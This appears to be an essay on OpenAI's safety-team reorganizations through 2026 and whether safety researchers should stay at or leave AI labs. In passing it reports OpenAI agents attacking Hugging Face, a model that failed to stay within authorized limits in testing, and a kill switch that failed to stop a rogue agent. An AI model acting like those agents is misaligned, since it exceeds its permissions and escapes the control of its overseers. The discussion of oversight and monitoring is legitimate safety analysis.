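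An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the remarks she quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute the numbers.

Kokotajlo thought that people had been "individually giving up", but he said he could not speak for all of them, and Schulman had denied leaving over a lack of support. Kokotajlo's account of what changed for those who stayed is more useful because he saw the change begin. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, as the communications and lobbying departments gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He also warned those who remained about groupthink, since majority views and people's incentives determine which opinions count as reasonable inside a company. If he is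 right, each departure makes the next objection seem a little less reasonable to those who remain.

He also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI's later papers on monitoring models' reasoning support this. The company kept many of the skills it needed for safety research but had fewer people able to argue about its priorities. Some prominent AI scientists, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, would not consider this much of a loss, because they think fears that AI threatens humanity are exaggerated.

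### Reorganizations after May 2024

OpenAI changed its safety teams several more times after it dissolved the Superalignment team.

| When | What changed | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI | Miles Brundage resigned, and the others moved to different teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, which promoted its mission of making AGI benefit everyone | All seven moved, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
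| July 2026 | OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI shut its Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times, though OpenAI denies it | Senior staff in existing teams took over the separate subjects |

Brundage mentioned the end of his team only in passing when he announced his resignation, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and thought OpenAI's leaders would largely agree. He treated whether the company would be ready in time as a separate question.

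Closing the team led to another departure. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy questions such as how to test for dangerous abilities, left about a month later. She told colleagues she was glad OpenAI had supported such unusual research but could no longer see a place there to continue it.

The end of Mission Alignment is weaker evidence about safety research, since the team's job, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, was to promote the company's stated mission. OpenAI created the team in September 2024, on the day Mira Murati announced that she was leaving. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up". By August he had left the company too.

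Heidecke's departure mattered more. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and replaced Lilian Weng in 2024 as head of the group that tested models and trained them to behave safely. In a memo that WIRED obtained, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Presumably the first merger either did not last or did not go far enough.

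Leaders outside OpenAI's safety teams also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month, as the company prepared for a stock-market listing. One source called the departures an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left the same summer. Ryan reported that Altman was also urging staff to drop "side quests", and that OpenAI had scaled back its video model, Sora, and was moving compute between projects. A safety team that closes in such a period may close because of general cost-cutting, but its work stops whatever the reason.

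### Safety staff inside model development

After OpenAI stopped keeping its Superalignment team separate from the rest of its research, some safety experts told The Information that the separation might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can propose a different reward or an extra test before the design is final, while a separate team has to persuade others to change the model.

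Mia Glaese, who took charge of the merged teams, was already OpenAI's head of alignment, which also fits this argument. The company had put a safety researcher, rather than a product manager, in charge of safety and some of its research.

The attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence against the merger. OpenAI's agents carried it out on 11–13 July, just after WIRED reported the new arrangement, so OpenAI had trained them under the old one. After the attack, OpenAI promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, more isolated test environments and significantly more compute for monitoring models' reasoning. These promises show what an integrated safety group can obtain after an accident. The Superalignment team had asked for compute before anything went wrong and did not get it.

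OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in favor of the merged structure. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* also reports that the company had stopped training its most advanced models. Critics of the July merger had predicted that a safety team inside research would have less power to block a product. Two months after the merger, OpenAI withheld a model because of its own tests, while it was seeking investors and preparing to sell shares.

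But the company was under unusual pressure in those weeks. METR's report on the attack had alarmed the public, and OpenAI had told more than 100 institutions about its agents' behaviour. Another embarrassing release could have hurt the company more than a delay. Nobody has reported who made the decision, or whether Glaese's staff argued for it against opposition. A separate safety team with the same test results might have persuaded the company just as easily. The episode does show that the company could still stop a launch after integration. We can learn little from it about long-term research, which rarely produces a test result that an executive must act on before a launch.

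David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, still thought the company was too reactive when he left that autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that it fixes problems only after they appear, citing a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He wants labs to have several independent safeguards, as nuclear plants and airports do, so that one mistake does not cause a disaster. His criticism is compatible with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI found the problem after building the model. The company says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

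### What exists at the end of 2026

OpenAI still has a large safety operation. It named Saachi Jain interim successor to Heidecke, and by August she was "our head of safety," with the research leaders for each risk reporting to her. She reports to Glaese, who still held her post in October. Paul Christiano now sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a model.

No one below Jain appears to cover all of catastrophic risk. Constantin found that no one seemed to have lost a job when the company redistributed the Preparedness team's work, but that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This could matter if an AI's abilities in separate areas become dangerous in combination. If an agent could both break into computers and improve its own code, for example, the leader of each group might judge their own part acceptable.

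None of the successor teams has a public goal and deadline like the Superalignment team's. The remaining structure is better suited to checking each new model than to answering a question that may take four years.

Tomek Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that since the October dismissals, former colleagues still at the company have said they are afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He has a dispute with the company and did not name the colleagues, but the firings would predictably cause such fear whether or not they were justified.

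The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November could give these employees another way to be heard. But according to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches staff from Apollo Research, one of the four organizations involved, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argues that employees are valuable because they tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked. Frightened employees are unlikely to do this if OpenAI has to know about the conversation first.

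### The case for staying

Access is the simplest reason to stay, and both OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving hold that some research needs a lab's models and compute.

The chance to influence real models is a stronger reason to stay. Chen said that the July merger would involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own researchers read the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry but put him on the team that worked with METR. If everyone who agreed with him had already resigned, METR might have had less help from inside.

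Hirschman made a version of the replacement argument, the worry that less concerned people will fill the empty posts. Parents who move a child from a bad public school to a private one still live in a society affected by the quality of public education, and officials who resign from a government cannot escape the effects of a disastrous war. He thought a government on a dangerous course needed some clear-sighted people to stay inside until the crisis came. An AI that escapes control would likewise endanger former employees as much as current ones.

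This argument is weaker if the lab would not refill the post. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, it left no vacancies for less concerned people to fill. People on those teams would have had to change subjects to stay, so they had less to protect than a researcher who tests models before release.

Hirschman also warned that people who stay as conditions get worse can convince themselves that they are needed more than ever, and may never leave. He drew this from officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration, where colleagues came to expect their objections and could safely ignore them. Kokotajlo's experience was similar. He had considered resigning before the 2023 board crisis and told Goldman that he should have done it then, though he thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI.

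Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that Brundage, who left, urged the employees who stayed to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company. His advice assumes that managers will tolerate employees who do so. Mikita Balesni raised concerns this way in summer 2026, when he took his proposal against opaque AI designs to colleagues, a senior executive and a board member. OpenAI fired him, for reasons the two sides dispute, and its research leaders later said they agreed that the industry should keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

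### The case for leaving

Brundage said he left because he wanted to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside" (quoted in Futurism's *The world is also not ready*). He and Kokotajlo both wanted to publish freely, and Kokotajlo gave up equity so he could criticize OpenAI. Irving and his co-founders kept Resolution out of the labs in case they need to raise the alarm.

Robinson reached the same decision reluctantly. He wrote that he ought to have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in OpenAI's thinking, but this was nearly impossible at the company's speed. A few weeks earlier he had posted that things at OpenAI were changing daily, but that he did not know if they were changing fast enough (Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*).

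Being free to choose what to study matters most to researchers whose subject isn't relevant to the next release. Campbell left for this reason, and Irving's group argues that safety research inside labs concentrates on too few approaches. A researcher who already works on monitoring has less to gain by leaving, since OpenAI is spending more on it.

Competition between labs is a third reason, but people who have left disagree about its effects. Dario Amodei argues that researchers who found a better company can force rivals to copy it. The labs' response to outside assessors partly supports him. Anthropic said it would admit them, Altman promised to match the offer, and OpenAI then announced a programme that Von Arx and others consider much narrower than he had promised. Joe Benton and Steven Adler instead think that moving to a rival lab adds to the race to AGI, so a departing researcher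 should go to a nonprofit or into policy. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called that race a "risky gamble" after leaving (Fortune (2025)).

Events in 2026 allow a rough comparison of speaking up from inside a lab and leaving it. Over the summer, Jasmine Wang and other staff at major AI developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI down so that safety research could keep up. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and within days Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing development. His resignation seems to have achieved more than the letter, but it came shortly after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which he told The Wall Street Journal had shocked him. METR could write that report only because OpenAI shared its records and people such as Korbak were still there to help interpret them.
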